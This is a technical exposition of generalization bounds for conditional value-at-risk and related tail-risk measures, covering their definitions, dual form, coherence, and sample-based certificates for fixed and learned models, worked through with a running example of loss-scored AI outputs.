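# Generalization bounds for tail-risk objectives such as conditional value-at-risk

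## Average loss, tail loss and what a generalization bound promises

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, where loss is a number that measures how bad an output or episode is, and higher is worse. With α = 0.01, it is the mean loss over the worst 1% of cases. The measure comes from finance, where analysts use it to gauge portfolio risk, and machine-learning researchers have adopted it for models whose rare failures matter more than their typical behaviour. A generalization bound for CVaR relates a model's CVaR on a finite sample to its CVaR on new data. Such bounds matter because developers can test an AI system on thousands or millions of outputs but never on all the outputs it will produce, and the ones they worry about most are often the rarest.

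Most machine learning work scores a model by its average loss. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) surveys the alternatives and lists what a good average does not guarantee: accuracy on small classes, performance for under-represented groups, behaviour after the data change, and resilience to rare catastrophic events. This is because the average can be low even when losses are large on a small share of the data.

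For example, a system might produce 10,000 outputs, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose 9,900 are harmless and have loss 0, 90 are mildly bad and have loss 0.2, and 10 have loss 1. The losses add up to 28, so the mean is 0.0028. A system with a loss of 0.0028 on every output would have the same mean but no bad outputs. For now, the 10,000 outputs are treated as the complete distribution, so a probability is a count divided by 10,000.

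### Exceedance probability, VaR and CVaR

The simplest tail measure is the exceedance probability, the probability that the loss reaches a fixed threshold t. In the example, it is 0.01 for t = 0.2 and 0.001 for t = 1. The user has to choose t in advance.

Value-at-risk (VaR) turns the question round: fix the fraction α and ask for the threshold. It is the smallest loss that at most a fraction α of cases exceed, or in symbols

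VaR = min { t : P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α }.

At α = 0.01 the VaR of the example is 0, because only 1% of the outputs have a loss above 0. At α = 0.001 it is 0.2. Neither number depends on how bad the ten worst outputs are, so both would be the same if those outputs had a loss of 100 instead of 1.

CVaR does depend on them. At α = 0.01 the worst 100 outputs are the 90 mild ones and the 10 severe ones, and their mean is 28/100 = 0.28, a hundred times the overall mean. At α = 0.001 only the ten severe outputs remain and CVaR is 1. At α = 1 it would be the ordinary mean. (Spectral risks generalize the idea by giving each quantile of the loss its own weight.)

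CVaR is the mean loss over exactly the worst fraction α of outcomes. If a block of equal losses straddles the boundary of that fraction, CVaR counts only the part of the block needed to make up α. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) worked out this definition in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. At α = 0.005, the worst 50 outputs are the ten severe ones plus 40 of the 90 mild ones, which gives a CVaR of (10 + 8)/50 = 0.36. Many texts instead define CVaR as the mean loss given that the loss is at least VaR, which is correct for continuous losses but not when losses tie, as they nearly always do in a sample or on a scale with a few grades.

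| α | VaR | Mean of losses at or above VaR | Mean of losses above VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |

The error in the first row is large, because at α = 0.01 the textbook definition returns the overall mean. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same slip when it first writes CVaR as a conditional mean, though its proofs use a formula that handles ties correctly. CVaR also changes continuously with α, whereas VaR in the example jumps from 0 to 0.2 when α drops below 0.01.

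Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR is the same quantity as expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev index CVaR by the confidence level 1 − α, so their level of 0.99 corresponds to α = 0.01 here.

### The minimization formula

The formula that handles ties comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who proved it for continuous losses and extended it to all loss distributions three years later:

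CVaR = min over θ of { θ + E[(L − θ)₊] / α }.

Here (L − θ)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds θ, or zero if it does not. Raising θ by a small step increases the first term by that step and decreases the second by the step times P(L > θ)/α, so it lowers their sum as long as more than a fraction α of the losses lie above θ. The minimizing θ is therefore VaR, where the expression equals the average of the worst fraction α of losses.

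In the example with α = 0.01, the expression equals 0 + 0.0028/0.01 = 0.28 at θ = 0. At θ = 0.2, only the ten severe outputs exceed the threshold, each by 0.8, so the expected excess is 0.0008 and the expression is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. At θ = 0.5 it is 0.55. Every θ from 0 to 0.2 attains the minimum, and the lower end of that range is VaR, as the theorem states. With α = 0.001, the expression equals 2.8 at θ = 0, and it equals 1 for every θ from 0.2 to 1.

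Setting θ = 0 also shows that CVaR is at most the mean divided by α when losses are never negative. A mean of 0.0028 therefore limits the average of the worst 1% of losses to 0.28, which is its exact value in the example. For the worst 0.1%, the limit is 2.8, which is uninformative because losses cannot exceed 1. Once α falls below the mean, the mean no longer limits the tail.

The formula matters even more for learning. For a fixed θ the expression is an ordinary average of one number per case, so that a developer can estimate it from a sample x₁, …, xₙ by replacing the expectation with the sample mean:

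empirical CVaR = min over θ of { θ + (1/(αn)) Σ (loss on xᵢ − θ)₊ }.

When αn is a whole number, this is exactly the mean of the αn largest losses in the sample. To train a model for low CVaR, one minimizes over its parameters and θ together, without first computing VaR for each candidate model. The formula also shows the difficulty, since the factor 1/α multiplies every excess and therefore any sampling error in the excesses.

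### CVaR as a worst-case average

A second description of CVaR involves no threshold. Suppose an adversary may reweight the cases, making some more frequent and others less, but may not multiply the probability of any case by more than 1/α. CVaR is the largest mean loss the adversary can reach:

CVaR = max over w of E[wL], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

This is the dual form. In the example with α = 0.01, each output starts with probability 1/10,000, and the adversary can raise it to at most 1/100. The adversary maximizes the expected loss by putting 1/100 on each of the 100 worst outputs and nothing on the rest, which gives 0.28.

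One half of the proof takes a line. For any allowed w and any θ,

E[wL] = θ + E[w(L − θ)] ≤ θ + E[(L − θ)₊]/α,

so no reweighted mean can exceed the minimum in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. The other half only needs weights that reach it, and Acerbi and Tasche construct them: 1/α on losses beyond VaR, a partial weight on any tie at VaR, and zero elsewhere.

The dual form shows that CVaR is an upper bound on the mean loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the cases, including groups nobody has thought to look for. If CVaR is 0.28 at α = 0.01, for example, any set of users who together receive at least 1% of the outputs has a mean loss of at most 0.28. The same bound holds if the data change, as long as no case becomes more than 1/α times as common as before. Whatever α is, the bound does not cover types of input that never occur under the test distribution, because reweighting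 can only amplify cases that already have some probability.

### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses they are:

- If one system's loss is never higher than another's, whatever happens, its risk is not higher either (monotonicity).
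- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk (translation invariance).
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor (positive homogeneity).
- The risk of a sum of losses is at most the sum of the separate risks (subadditivity).

VaR has the first three properties but lacks subadditivity, which Embrechts and Wang identify as the key property that separates coherent measures from VaR.

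The VaR of a sum of losses can exceed the sum of their VaRs. For example, a pipeline's loss on each run is the sum of its two components' losses. Over 10,000 runs, each component has a loss of 1 on 60 runs and 0 on the rest, and the two never fail on the same run. At α = 0.01, each component has a VaR of 0 because it fails on fewer than 100 runs, but the pipeline has a VaR of 1 because it fails on 120. The CVaR is 0.6 for each component and 1 for the pipeline, which is less than the components' total of 1.2.

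*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* proves that CVaR is coherent for every loss distribution. The two conditional means in the table above are not coherent in general, which is why ties need careful treatment. Coherence also helps with optimization. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity together make a measure convex, so if each loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, CVaR is convex in them too, and every local minimum is a global one. Neural networks do not meet that condition, but for simpler models that do, CVaR has a considerable advantage over VaR, which can have many local minima as a function of the parameters.

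### Losses that are only yes or no

Many of the failures that worry AI developers come without grades: the model gave away the dangerous instructions or it did not. Let the loss be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is at least α, failures fill the whole of the worst fraction α and CVaR is 1. If p is smaller, they fill a share p/α of it. Hence

CVaR = min(1, p/α).

The minimization formula gives the same result. For θ between 0 and 1, the expression being minimized is θ + p(1 − θ)/α, a straight line that equals p/α at θ = 0 and 1 at θ = 1, so its minimum is the smaller of those two values.

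For a yes/no loss, CVaR is the failure rate p on a different scale. Certifying that CVaR at α = 0.01 is at most 0.1 is the same task as certifying that p is at most 0.001. CVaR also doesn't distinguish between failure rates above α. At α = 0.01, systems that fail 2% and 50% of the time both have a CVaR of 1. CVaR adds something to the failure rate only when losses vary in severity and the severity of the bad cases matters as well as their number.

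### From a sample to new data

So far the whole distribution was known. In practice a developer has a sample of n observations, which the basic theory assumes are independent draws from the distribution that will produce the new data. The developer also has a hypothesis class, the set of models the learning method may choose from. The usual method, empirical risk minimization, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the sample, while its tail counterpart picks the one with the lowest empirical CVaR.

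A generalization bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk on new data exceeds the measured risk by at most a stated margin. The resulting number for a particular model and sample is called a certificate. δ and α are both small probabilities and easy to confuse. δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unlucky that the certificate is false, and α is the share of the model's outputs in the tail. A certificate with δ = 0.05 and α = 0.001 concerns the worst 0.1% of outputs, and the procedure that issues it may be wrong for one sample in twenty. Some theorems instead bound the excess CVaR, which is the CVaR of the chosen model minus that of the best model in the class. This excess can be small even if every model in the class has a very high CVaR.

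For average loss the theory is old and the margins are small. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and have standard deviation σ, a classical inequality that Holland and Tanabe quote puts the sample mean of one fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

σ √(2 log(2/δ)/n) + log(2/δ)/(3n)

of the true mean. The first term dominates for large n, so the margin is of order 1/√n and halving it takes four times the data. In the running example σ is about 0.037. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin comes to 0.0011, and a measured mean of 0.0028 certifies a true mean of at most 0.0039.

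This guarantee is weaker when the sample is also used to choose the model. A model can score well because the sample happened to suit it, and searching through many models makes it more likely that the best scorer is one of these, which is overfitting. The standard remedy for a finite class of N models is to split δ among them, which replaces log(2/δ) with log(2N/δ). With 1,000 models that each have σ at most 0.037, the margin grows only from 0.0011 to about 0.0020.

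Tail loss is harder to estimate than average loss. If a test draws 1,000 outputs from the example distribution instead of 10,000, the expected number of observations in the worst fraction α, called the effective tail sample size αn, is 10 at α = 0.01. The expected number of severe outputs is one, and with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%, the sample contains none. The empirical CVaR is then at most 0.2, while the true value is 0.28. If 100 candidate models all have this loss distribution but fail on unrelated inputs, about 37 of them will show no severe failure in the test. A developer who selects the model with the lowest empirical CVaR will almost certainly pick one of those, and its measured CVaR will be well below its true CVaR.

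Acerbi and Tasche proved that the mean of the αn worst observations converges to the true CVaR as n grows. Their theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, which a developer with a fixed test budget needs. Mulumudi and colleagues give a rate that holds even for unbounded losses. Like the bound for the average, their bound grows with the logarithm of the number of models, but it also has a factor of 1/α, which is 100 for the worst 1%.

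A better bound may be possible for losses between 0 and 1. Empirical CVaR is roughly an average of αn numbers, which suggests an error of order 1/√(αn), and lower bounds on the sample size that any method needs confirm that αn is the quantity that matters. With 10,000 observations, 1/√n is 0.01, while 1/√(αn) is 0.1 for the worst 1% and about 0.3 for the worst 0.1%, where the estimate relies on only ten observations.

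## Proofs for one fixed model: bounding exceedance probability, value-at-risk and CVaR

The simplest guarantees are for a single model that the developer fixed before drawing the test data. Because the data did not influence the choice of model, the proofs need no correction for overfitting. From here on, the 10,000 outputs in the running example are a test sample rather than the whole distribution. Of these, 9,900 have a loss of 0, 90 have a loss of 0.2 and 10 have a loss of 1. All certificates in this section have 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

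### Exceedance probability

Fix a threshold t and call every loss of at least t a failure. If a failure has probability p, the number of failures K in n independent tests follows a binomial distribution. Suppose the test turns up k failures. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the value p* at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) (p*)ʲ (1 − p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

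The bound p* lies below the true p only when the observed count is so low that, under the true p, a count that low or lower has probability less than δ. Such counts have total probability less than δ, so p* lies below p with probability less than δ. The proof uses no approximation and holds for every sample size.

In the example, 10 of the 10,000 losses reach t = 1, and the bound certifies an exceedance probability of at most 0.0017, about 70% above the measured rate of 0.001. At t = 0.2, 100 losses reach the threshold, and the bound is 0.0118, about 18% above the measured rate of 0.01. The relative precision depends on the number of losses that reach the threshold, so it differs even though both bounds use the same 10,000 tests.

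With no failures at all, the equation reduces to (1 − p*)ⁿ = δ, which gives p* ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. To certify a failure probability of p, a developer therefore needs about

n ≈ ln(1/δ)/p

tests without a failure. At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so p = 0.001 takes 2,995 clean tests and p = 0.000001 takes about three million. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison: going from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of tests by only 2.3.

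A single failure raises the number of tests required for p = 0.001 from 2,995 to about 4,740. The developer also has to choose n in advance. Suppose a developer plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742, passing the system if there are no more failures. A system with p exactly equal to 0.001 passes this procedure with probability 7.6%, so the confidence is below the claimed 95%.

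For a yes/no loss there is nothing more to certify, since p also determines CVaR. For graded losses, the exceedance probability doesn't measure severity. A certificate for t = 0.2 is the same whether the failures have a loss of 0.2 or 1. For a higher threshold, it implies only that the same bound holds, since exceeding a higher threshold can't be more likely.

### Value-at-risk

VaR is at most t exactly when P(L > t) ≤ α, so the binomial distribution also gives a bound on VaR. The developer doesn't have to pick a threshold, because it comes from the sample.

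Each draw is at least as large as the VaR with probability at least α. This follows from the definition: for any t below VaR, P(L ≤ t) is less than 1 − α, so more than a fraction α of the distribution lies above t, and letting t rise to VaR gives P(L ≥ VaR) ≥ α. The k-th largest observation can fall short of VaR only if fewer than k of the n draws reach VaR, and the probability of that is at most

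P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1).

If k is small enough to make this probability at most δ, the k-th largest observation is a valid upper bound on VaR. The proof holds for a loss distribution of any shape, even when observations are tied.

For k = 1 the condition is (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the smallest sample size that satisfies it is n = 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05. The largest of 299 sampled losses is therefore at least the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. This bound fails only if all 299 losses fall below the 99th percentile.

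With a larger sample, a less extreme observation can serve as the bound. When n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, about 100 draws should fall in the tail, and k can be as high as 84. The 84th-largest loss in the example is 0.2, so the certificate is VaR ≤ 0.2, against a measured VaR of 0. At α = 0.001, k can be at most 5. The fifth-largest loss is 1, so the bound is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1.

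Like VaR itself, the certificate doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are, so the bound needs no assumption about extreme losses. A developer who cares about the size of those losses may want to certify CVaR instead.

### CVaR when losses lie between 0 and 1

A bound on CVaR has to control the whole tail at once. One way is to control the whole distribution. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies to quantiles and CVaR of simulated systems, compares the true distribution function F(s) = P(L ≤ s) with the fraction of sample losses that are at most s. With probability at least 1 − δ the two differ by no more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) at every s simultaneously. An upper bound on CVaR only needs protection against a tail that is heavier than it looks, and for that direction alone the margin is

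Δ = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for δ ≤ 1/2.

The step from here to CVaR uses the minimization formula. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected excess over θ is the area under the exceedance curve to the right of θ:

E[(L − θ)₊] = ∫ (from θ to 1) P(L > s) ds.

If each exceedance probability is at most Δ above its sample value, the area is at most (1 − θ)Δ above its sample value. Hence, for every θ between 0 and 1,

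CVaR ≤ θ + (1/(αn)) Σ (Lᵢ − θ)₊ + (1 − θ)Δ/α.

Choosing the θ that minimizes the first two terms, and replacing 1 − θ by 1, gives

CVaR ≤ empirical CVaR + Δ/α.

The error is of order 1/(α√n). With n = 10,000, Δ is 0.0122, and dividing by α = 0.01 gives 1.22. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous for any sample.

The DKW margin is so loose here because it has the same width at every threshold, while sampling error varies. At this sample size, the standard error is 0.005 for an exceedance probability near one half and 0.001, a twelfth of Δ, for one near 0.01. VaR bounds derived from DKW have the same problem. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) brackets VaR between two sample quantiles in this way, again with no assumption on the tail. At α = 0.01, the bracket has no upper end until the sample reaches about 74,000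 observations, compared with 299 for the exact binomial argument.

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives a tighter bound from DKW. The bound is the CVaR of the sample distribution after a probability of Δ is moved from the smallest losses to the largest possible loss. The worst fraction α then consists of probability Δ at that maximum and probability α − Δ on the largest sample losses. Minimizing the full right-hand side of the inequality above over θ, without first discarding the factor 1 − θ, gives the same bound. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) extends the construction to samples from a different distribution, provided its discrepancy from the target has a known limit, and recovers the earlier bound in one case.

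Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper bound significantly tighter than its predecessor in most of their experiments. The bound is still uninformative when α is smaller than Δ, because the entire worst α fraction of losses is then set to the maximum loss and the bound equals 1. At α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is informative only when n exceeds about 15,000.

Looking only at the tail gives a better rate. When θ equals VaR, the excess (L − θ)₊ is nonzero with probability at most α, so its variance is at most α and the standard error of its sample mean is at most √(α/n). Dividing by α gives 1/√(αn) rather than 1/(α√n). The developer has to estimate VaR from the same sample, which complicates the proof but doesn't change the order. *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) established this rate for the direction that matters here, where the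 sample estimate of the risk is too low. *Deviation inequalities for an estimator of the conditional value-at-risk* (Wang and Gao, 2010) obtained the right dependence on α in the other direction too.

Brown's proof covers only continuous losses, which excludes any scale with a few grades. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, drop that condition and give explicit constants, by reducing CVaR to an ordinary mean. Their margin has the leading term

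√(2.4 · CVaR · ln(1/δ)/(αn)),

plus smaller terms, with confidence 1 − 2δ. It shrinks when CVaR itself is small. In the example, setting δ = 0.025 and solving for CVaR gives a certificate of 0.60.

The binomial bound can do better still on this sample. Since no excess over θ can be larger than 1 − θ, the minimization formula implies

CVaR ≤ θ + (1 − θ) P(L > θ)/α.

Suppose the developer chose θ = 0.2 before the test. Ten losses exceed it, so P(L > 0.2) is at most 0.0017 and CVaR is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.34. A developer with no good guess for θ can split δ over the ten thresholds 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 and use the best one, which raises the certificate to 0.37. The method treats every loss above θ as if it were 1, the worst possible value. It works well here because all the losses above 0.2 do equal 1, but it would do badly if most of them were only slightly above θ.

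The table gives the certificates for the example at α = 0.01, and for a sample ten times as large with the same proportions. The empirical CVaR is 0.28 in both.

| Upper bound on CVaR | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical CVaR plus Δ/α | 1.50 (vacuous) | 0.67 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 1 (vacuous) | 0.59 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Binomial bound with θ = 0.2 chosen in advance | 0.34 | 0.29 |

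### Losses with no upper limit

A sample alone can't bound CVaR for losses with no natural maximum, such as dollar damages or counts of people harmed. A test of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing an event with a probability of one in a million. If that event carries a loss of one million, it raises CVaR at α = 0.01 to at least 100, and if it carries a loss of one billion, to at least 100,000. When the test misses the event, the sample looks the same in either case. Any formula that computes a finite upper limit on CVaR from the sample will therefore be wrong almost always for some distribution, so the developer has to add an assumption about how large or how frequent extreme losses can be.

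Thomas and Learned-Miller mistakenly wrote that their upper bound did not depend on the upper limit of the loss, which would contradict the argument just given. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, stating that the bound requires an upper limit on the loss but no lower limit.

One possible assumption is that the loss has a light tail. A loss is sub-Gaussian if its tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal distribution, with a parameter σ in place of the standard deviation, and sub-exponential if its tail falls off at least as fast as that of an exponential distribution. Kolla and colleagues were the first to prove CVaR bounds for these classes, but their bounds are of little use for safety because they limit the probability that the empirical CVaR is too high, whereas a certificate has to guard against its being too low.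 Their conditions are also impossible to meet. For sub-Gaussian losses with mean μ, they require σ to be small enough that exp(−(VaR − μ)²/(2σ²)) < α. But for a continuous loss, α equals P(L ≥ VaR), which by the standard sub-Gaussian tail bound is at most the same exponential, so no continuous loss meets the condition. The condition for sub-exponential losses fails in the same way.

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) proved a replacement that bounds both overestimation and underestimation. For light-tailed losses, the error is of order 1/(α√n), with a constant that depends on the density of the loss near VaR. A developer who doesn't know that density can't compute a certificate from the bound, although it still shows how fast the error shrinks.

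*A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019) bounds the error of empirical CVaR without using the density. The Wasserstein distance W between two loss distributions on the real line is the area between their distribution functions. The paper shows that the CVaRs of two distributions at distance W differ by at most W/α. For every θ, (L − θ)₊ changes by no more than L does, so its expectations under the two distributions differ by at most W. The minimization formula divides this expectation by α, so its objectives differ by at most W/α at every θ, and so do their minima. Empirical CVaR is the CVaR of the sample's own distribution, so its error is at most 1/α times the Wasserstein distance between the sample and true distributions. This distance can be small even when losses are unbounded, whereas the DKW bound is then infinite because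 it multiplies the margin by the range of the loss.

A factor of 1/α again appears outside the root, because the area includes errors across the whole distribution and not just the tail. Their constants are also unspecified, but Mhammedi and colleagues give explicit ones. By their formula, the leading term alone gives a margin of about 3σ for a σ-sub-Gaussian loss with n = 10,000 and α = 0.01. The CVaR of a normal distribution at that level is only 2.7 standard deviations above its mean. They conjecture that the factor of 1/α could move inside the root, which would reduce it to 1/√α, as it does for bounded losses.

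A weaker assumption is that E[Lᵖ] is at most u for some p > 1. By Hölder's inequality, an event with probability q then contributes at most u^(1/p) q^(1−1/p) to the mean, and at most 1/α times that to CVaR. The events that a sample of size n is likely to miss have q of order 1/n, so the sample can miss a part of CVaR of order n^(−(p−1)/p)/α. Prashanth and colleagues reach this rate for p between 1 and 2, with an estimator that discards observations above a slowly growing cutoff. Halving the error takes four times the data when p = 2, eight times when p = 1.5, and about two thousand times when p = 1.1.

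The estimator discards the largest losses, even though it estimates their average, because under heavy tails one enormous observation can dominate the sample mean and make it much less reliable than the theory allows. The moment assumption limits the error from ignoring such observations. But the developer has to know u to set the cutoff, and can't confirm its value from the sample.

Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, build a more practical estimator for non-negative losses with finite variance:

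1. Split the sample in two and estimate VaR from one half.
2. In the other half, replace every loss below that estimate by zero.
3. Estimate the mean of the resulting numbers with a method that tolerates outliers, and divide by α.

One such method, median-of-means, splits the data into groups, averages each and takes the median of the averages, so a single extreme loss can distort only one average. For this and several similar methods, Holland and Haress prove an error bound of order 1/(α√n) with high probability.

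Besides finite variance, their theorem requires the distribution function to be continuous and, near VaR, to rise at a rate between two positive limits, γ and λ. The lower limit is needed because a small error in the sample quantile's probability level becomes a large error in VaR where the function is nearly flat, and the upper limit because a small error in VaR shifts a lot of probability into or out of the tail where the function is steep. The error bound contains the ratio λ/γ, which the developer doesn't know. Losses scored on a scale with only a few grades don't meet the requirement, because their distribution function rises in jumps.

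Holland and Haress compare this with a result by Kagrecha and colleagues that needs only a finite second moment. In that result, the sample size grows as 1/(α³ε⁴), where ε is the error. With a second moment of 1, α = 0.01 and ε = 1, the full bound requires about three billion observations. Assumptions about the shape of the distribution near VaR therefore greatly reduce the data needed, if they are true.

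### From CVaR to the probability of a severe loss

CVaR is an average, and someone deciding whether to deploy a system may care more about how often a loss reaches some level t. The two are connected. For a loss that is never negative and has CVaR below t,

P(L ≥ t) ≤ α · CVaR/t.

The proof uses the dual form, in which CVaR is the largest mean we can get by multiplying probabilities by weights of at most 1/α. Let p = P(L ≥ t). If p were at least α, we could give outcomes with L ≥ t a weight of 1/p and all others zero. The mean would then be at least t, contradicting the assumption that CVaR is below t, so p < α. We can therefore give the outcomes with L ≥ t a weight of 1/α and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. The outcomes with L ≥ t contribute at least pt/α to the reweighted mean, and the others contribute at least zero because no loss is negative. So CVaR ≥ pt/α,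 which rearranges to the claim.

The standard Markov inequality gives P(L ≥ t) ≤ E[L]/t. The CVaR version is never looser, because α · CVaR can't exceed the mean of a non-negative loss.

We can check how tight the conversion is by again treating the 10,000 outputs as the full distribution, so that P(L ≥ 1) is exactly 0.001. At α = 0.01, CVaR is 0.28 and the conversion gives a bound of 0.0028, which equals Markov's bound because the worst 1% contains every loss above zero. The bound falls to 0.0018 at α = 0.005, where CVaR is 0.36, and to 0.0012 at α = 0.002, where CVaR is 0.6. At α = 0.001, CVaR reaches 1 and the conversion no longer applies. The bound is therefore tightest when α is slightly larger than the probability being bounded.

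When the outputs are treated as a test sample again, the certificate replaces the true CVaR. At α = 0.01, the certificate of 0.60 limits P(L ≥ 1) to 0.006, and the one of 0.34 limits it to 0.0034. Counting failures directly gave 0.0017, so a developer who cares about one known threshold is better off counting failures. A CVaR certificate, however, covers all thresholds above its own value at once, including ones that nobody considered before the test. For example, the certificate of 0.34 also limits P(L ≥ 0.5) to 0.0068.

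CVaR does not determine how the loss is distributed within the worst fraction α. A CVaR of 0.1 at α = 0.01 may mean that each of the worst 1% of outputs has a loss of 0.1. If the loss is unbounded, it may also mean that one output in a million has a loss of 1,000 and the rest have none. The conversion allows exactly this frequency, since 0.01 × 0.1/1,000 is one in a million. A system that produces a million outputs a day would then cause such a loss about once a day.

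## Proofs for learned models: uniform convergence of empirical CVaR

A certificate for a fixed model stops being valid when the developer uses the same data to choose the model. Suppose a developer runs the 2,995-test check for a failure rate of 0.001 on 100 versions of a system. All of them fail slightly more often than that, and they fail on unrelated inputs. Each version has about a 5% chance of a clean run, so there is a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) that at least one passes and the developer deploys it with a false certificate.

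Splitting δ = 0.05 among the versions, as is done for average loss, raises the number of clean tests each version needs from 2,995 to about 7,600. Training has the same problem on a larger scale. It searches through infinitely many parameter settings, so δ can't be split among them one by one.

### Bounding every model at once

Uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical and true CVaR differ by at most some ε for every model in the hypothesis class simultaneously. The certificate "true CVaR is at most empirical CVaR plus ε" then holds however the developer picked the model. It also limits excess CVaR. If ĥ has the lowest empirical CVaR in the class and h* the lowest true CVaR, then

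CVaR(ĥ) ≤ empirical CVaR(ĥ) + ε ≤ empirical CVaR(h*) + ε ≤ CVaR(h*) + 2ε.

The middle step requires that ĥ minimizes empirical CVaR. There is rarely a proof that a trained neural network does this, but the first inequality holds either way.

To find ε, we can treat the threshold θ in the minimization formula as one more parameter of the model. Let D be the largest gap, over all models and all thresholds, between the sample mean of (L − θ)₊ and its true mean. Then

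|CVaR − empirical CVaR| ≤ D/α for every model.

The reason is the same as for the Wasserstein bound. The true and sample expressions differ by at most D/α at every θ, so their minima also differ by at most D/α.

The extra parameter costs little. For losses between 0 and 1, only thresholds between 0 and 1 matter, and moving θ by a small step changes (L − θ)₊ by at most that step. A grid of n thresholds therefore represents all of them with an error of at most 2/n. With N models this leaves Nn ordinary averages of numbers between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, gives

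D ≤ √(ln(2Nn/δ)/(2n)) + 2/n.

Dividing by α gives a margin of order (1/α)√(log(Nn/δ)/n). As in the DKW margin, the factor 1/α is outside the square root because the argument uses the same error bound at every threshold.

### A better rate for bounded losses

Mhammedi and colleagues obtained a rate of 1/√(αn) for a single model by reducing CVaR to an ordinary mean, and a version of their argument extends to many models. For each model with loss L, let w be the weights that attain the maximum in the dual form of CVaR under the true distribution. These weights don't depend on the sample, and they satisfy E[w] = 1 and E[wL] = CVaR.

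Now apply the same weights to the sample. Their sample average W will not be exactly 1, but after division by max(W, 1) they are weights that an adversary on the sample could also use, so

empirical CVaR ≥ (sample mean of wL) / max(W, 1).

Both averages are close to their expected values. Since w is at most 1/α, E[w²] is at most E[w]/α = 1/α. Since L is at most 1, E[(wL)²] is at most CVaR/α. The standard errors are therefore at most 1/√(αn) and √(CVaR/(αn)). Splitting δ among N models gives a margin of order

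√(log(N/δ)/(αn)).

Infinite classes obey a similar bound if their complexity, measured for example by the pseudo-dimension d, is limited. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of cases that can each be given a cut-off so that the models produce every possible combination of losses above and below the cut-offs. A refinement of classical Vapnik-Chervonenkis theory limits the underestimation of every exceedance probability p at once to the order of √(p(d log n + log(1/δ))/n), which is smaller for rarer events. Beyond VaR, p is at most α, so adding up these errors over the tail and dividing by α gives a margin of order √((d log n + log(1/δ))/(αn)). Thresholds below VaR have larger errors, but there the true expression exceeds CVaR by enough to keep the total at the same order.

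With a small tail sample, even a logarithmic penalty noticeably loosens the bound. Suppose the losses in the running example came from a model the developer picked as the best of 1,000. At α = 0.01, the binomial certificate with θ = 0.2 chosen in advance rises from 0.34 for a fixed model to 0.43. The certificate of Mhammedi and colleagues, which was 0.60, becomes vacuous.

### Rademacher complexity and a wider family of risks

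The number of models in a class and its dimension do not depend on the data. Lee, Park and Shin (2020), in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, proved a bound using the Rademacher average of the class, which does. It is computed by attaching a random sign, +1 or −1, to each observation, finding the model whose losses correlate best with the signs, and averaging that best correlation over many random draws of the signs. The result measures how easily the class fits noise. It is zero for a single model and at most √(2 ln N/n) for N models with losses between 0 and 1. For a neural network, it can be far smaller than the number of parameters suggests if the network's losses vary little on the data.

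The theorem covers all optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs), a family of risks of the form

min over θ of { θ + E[φ(L − θ)] },

where φ is a convex, non-decreasing function with φ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. CVaR has φ(t) = t₊/α. Entropic risk, which weights losses exponentially, has φ(t) = (e^(γt) − 1)/γ. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's empirical and true OCE differ by at most

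Λ · ( 2ℛ + (2 + √ln(2/δ))/√n ),

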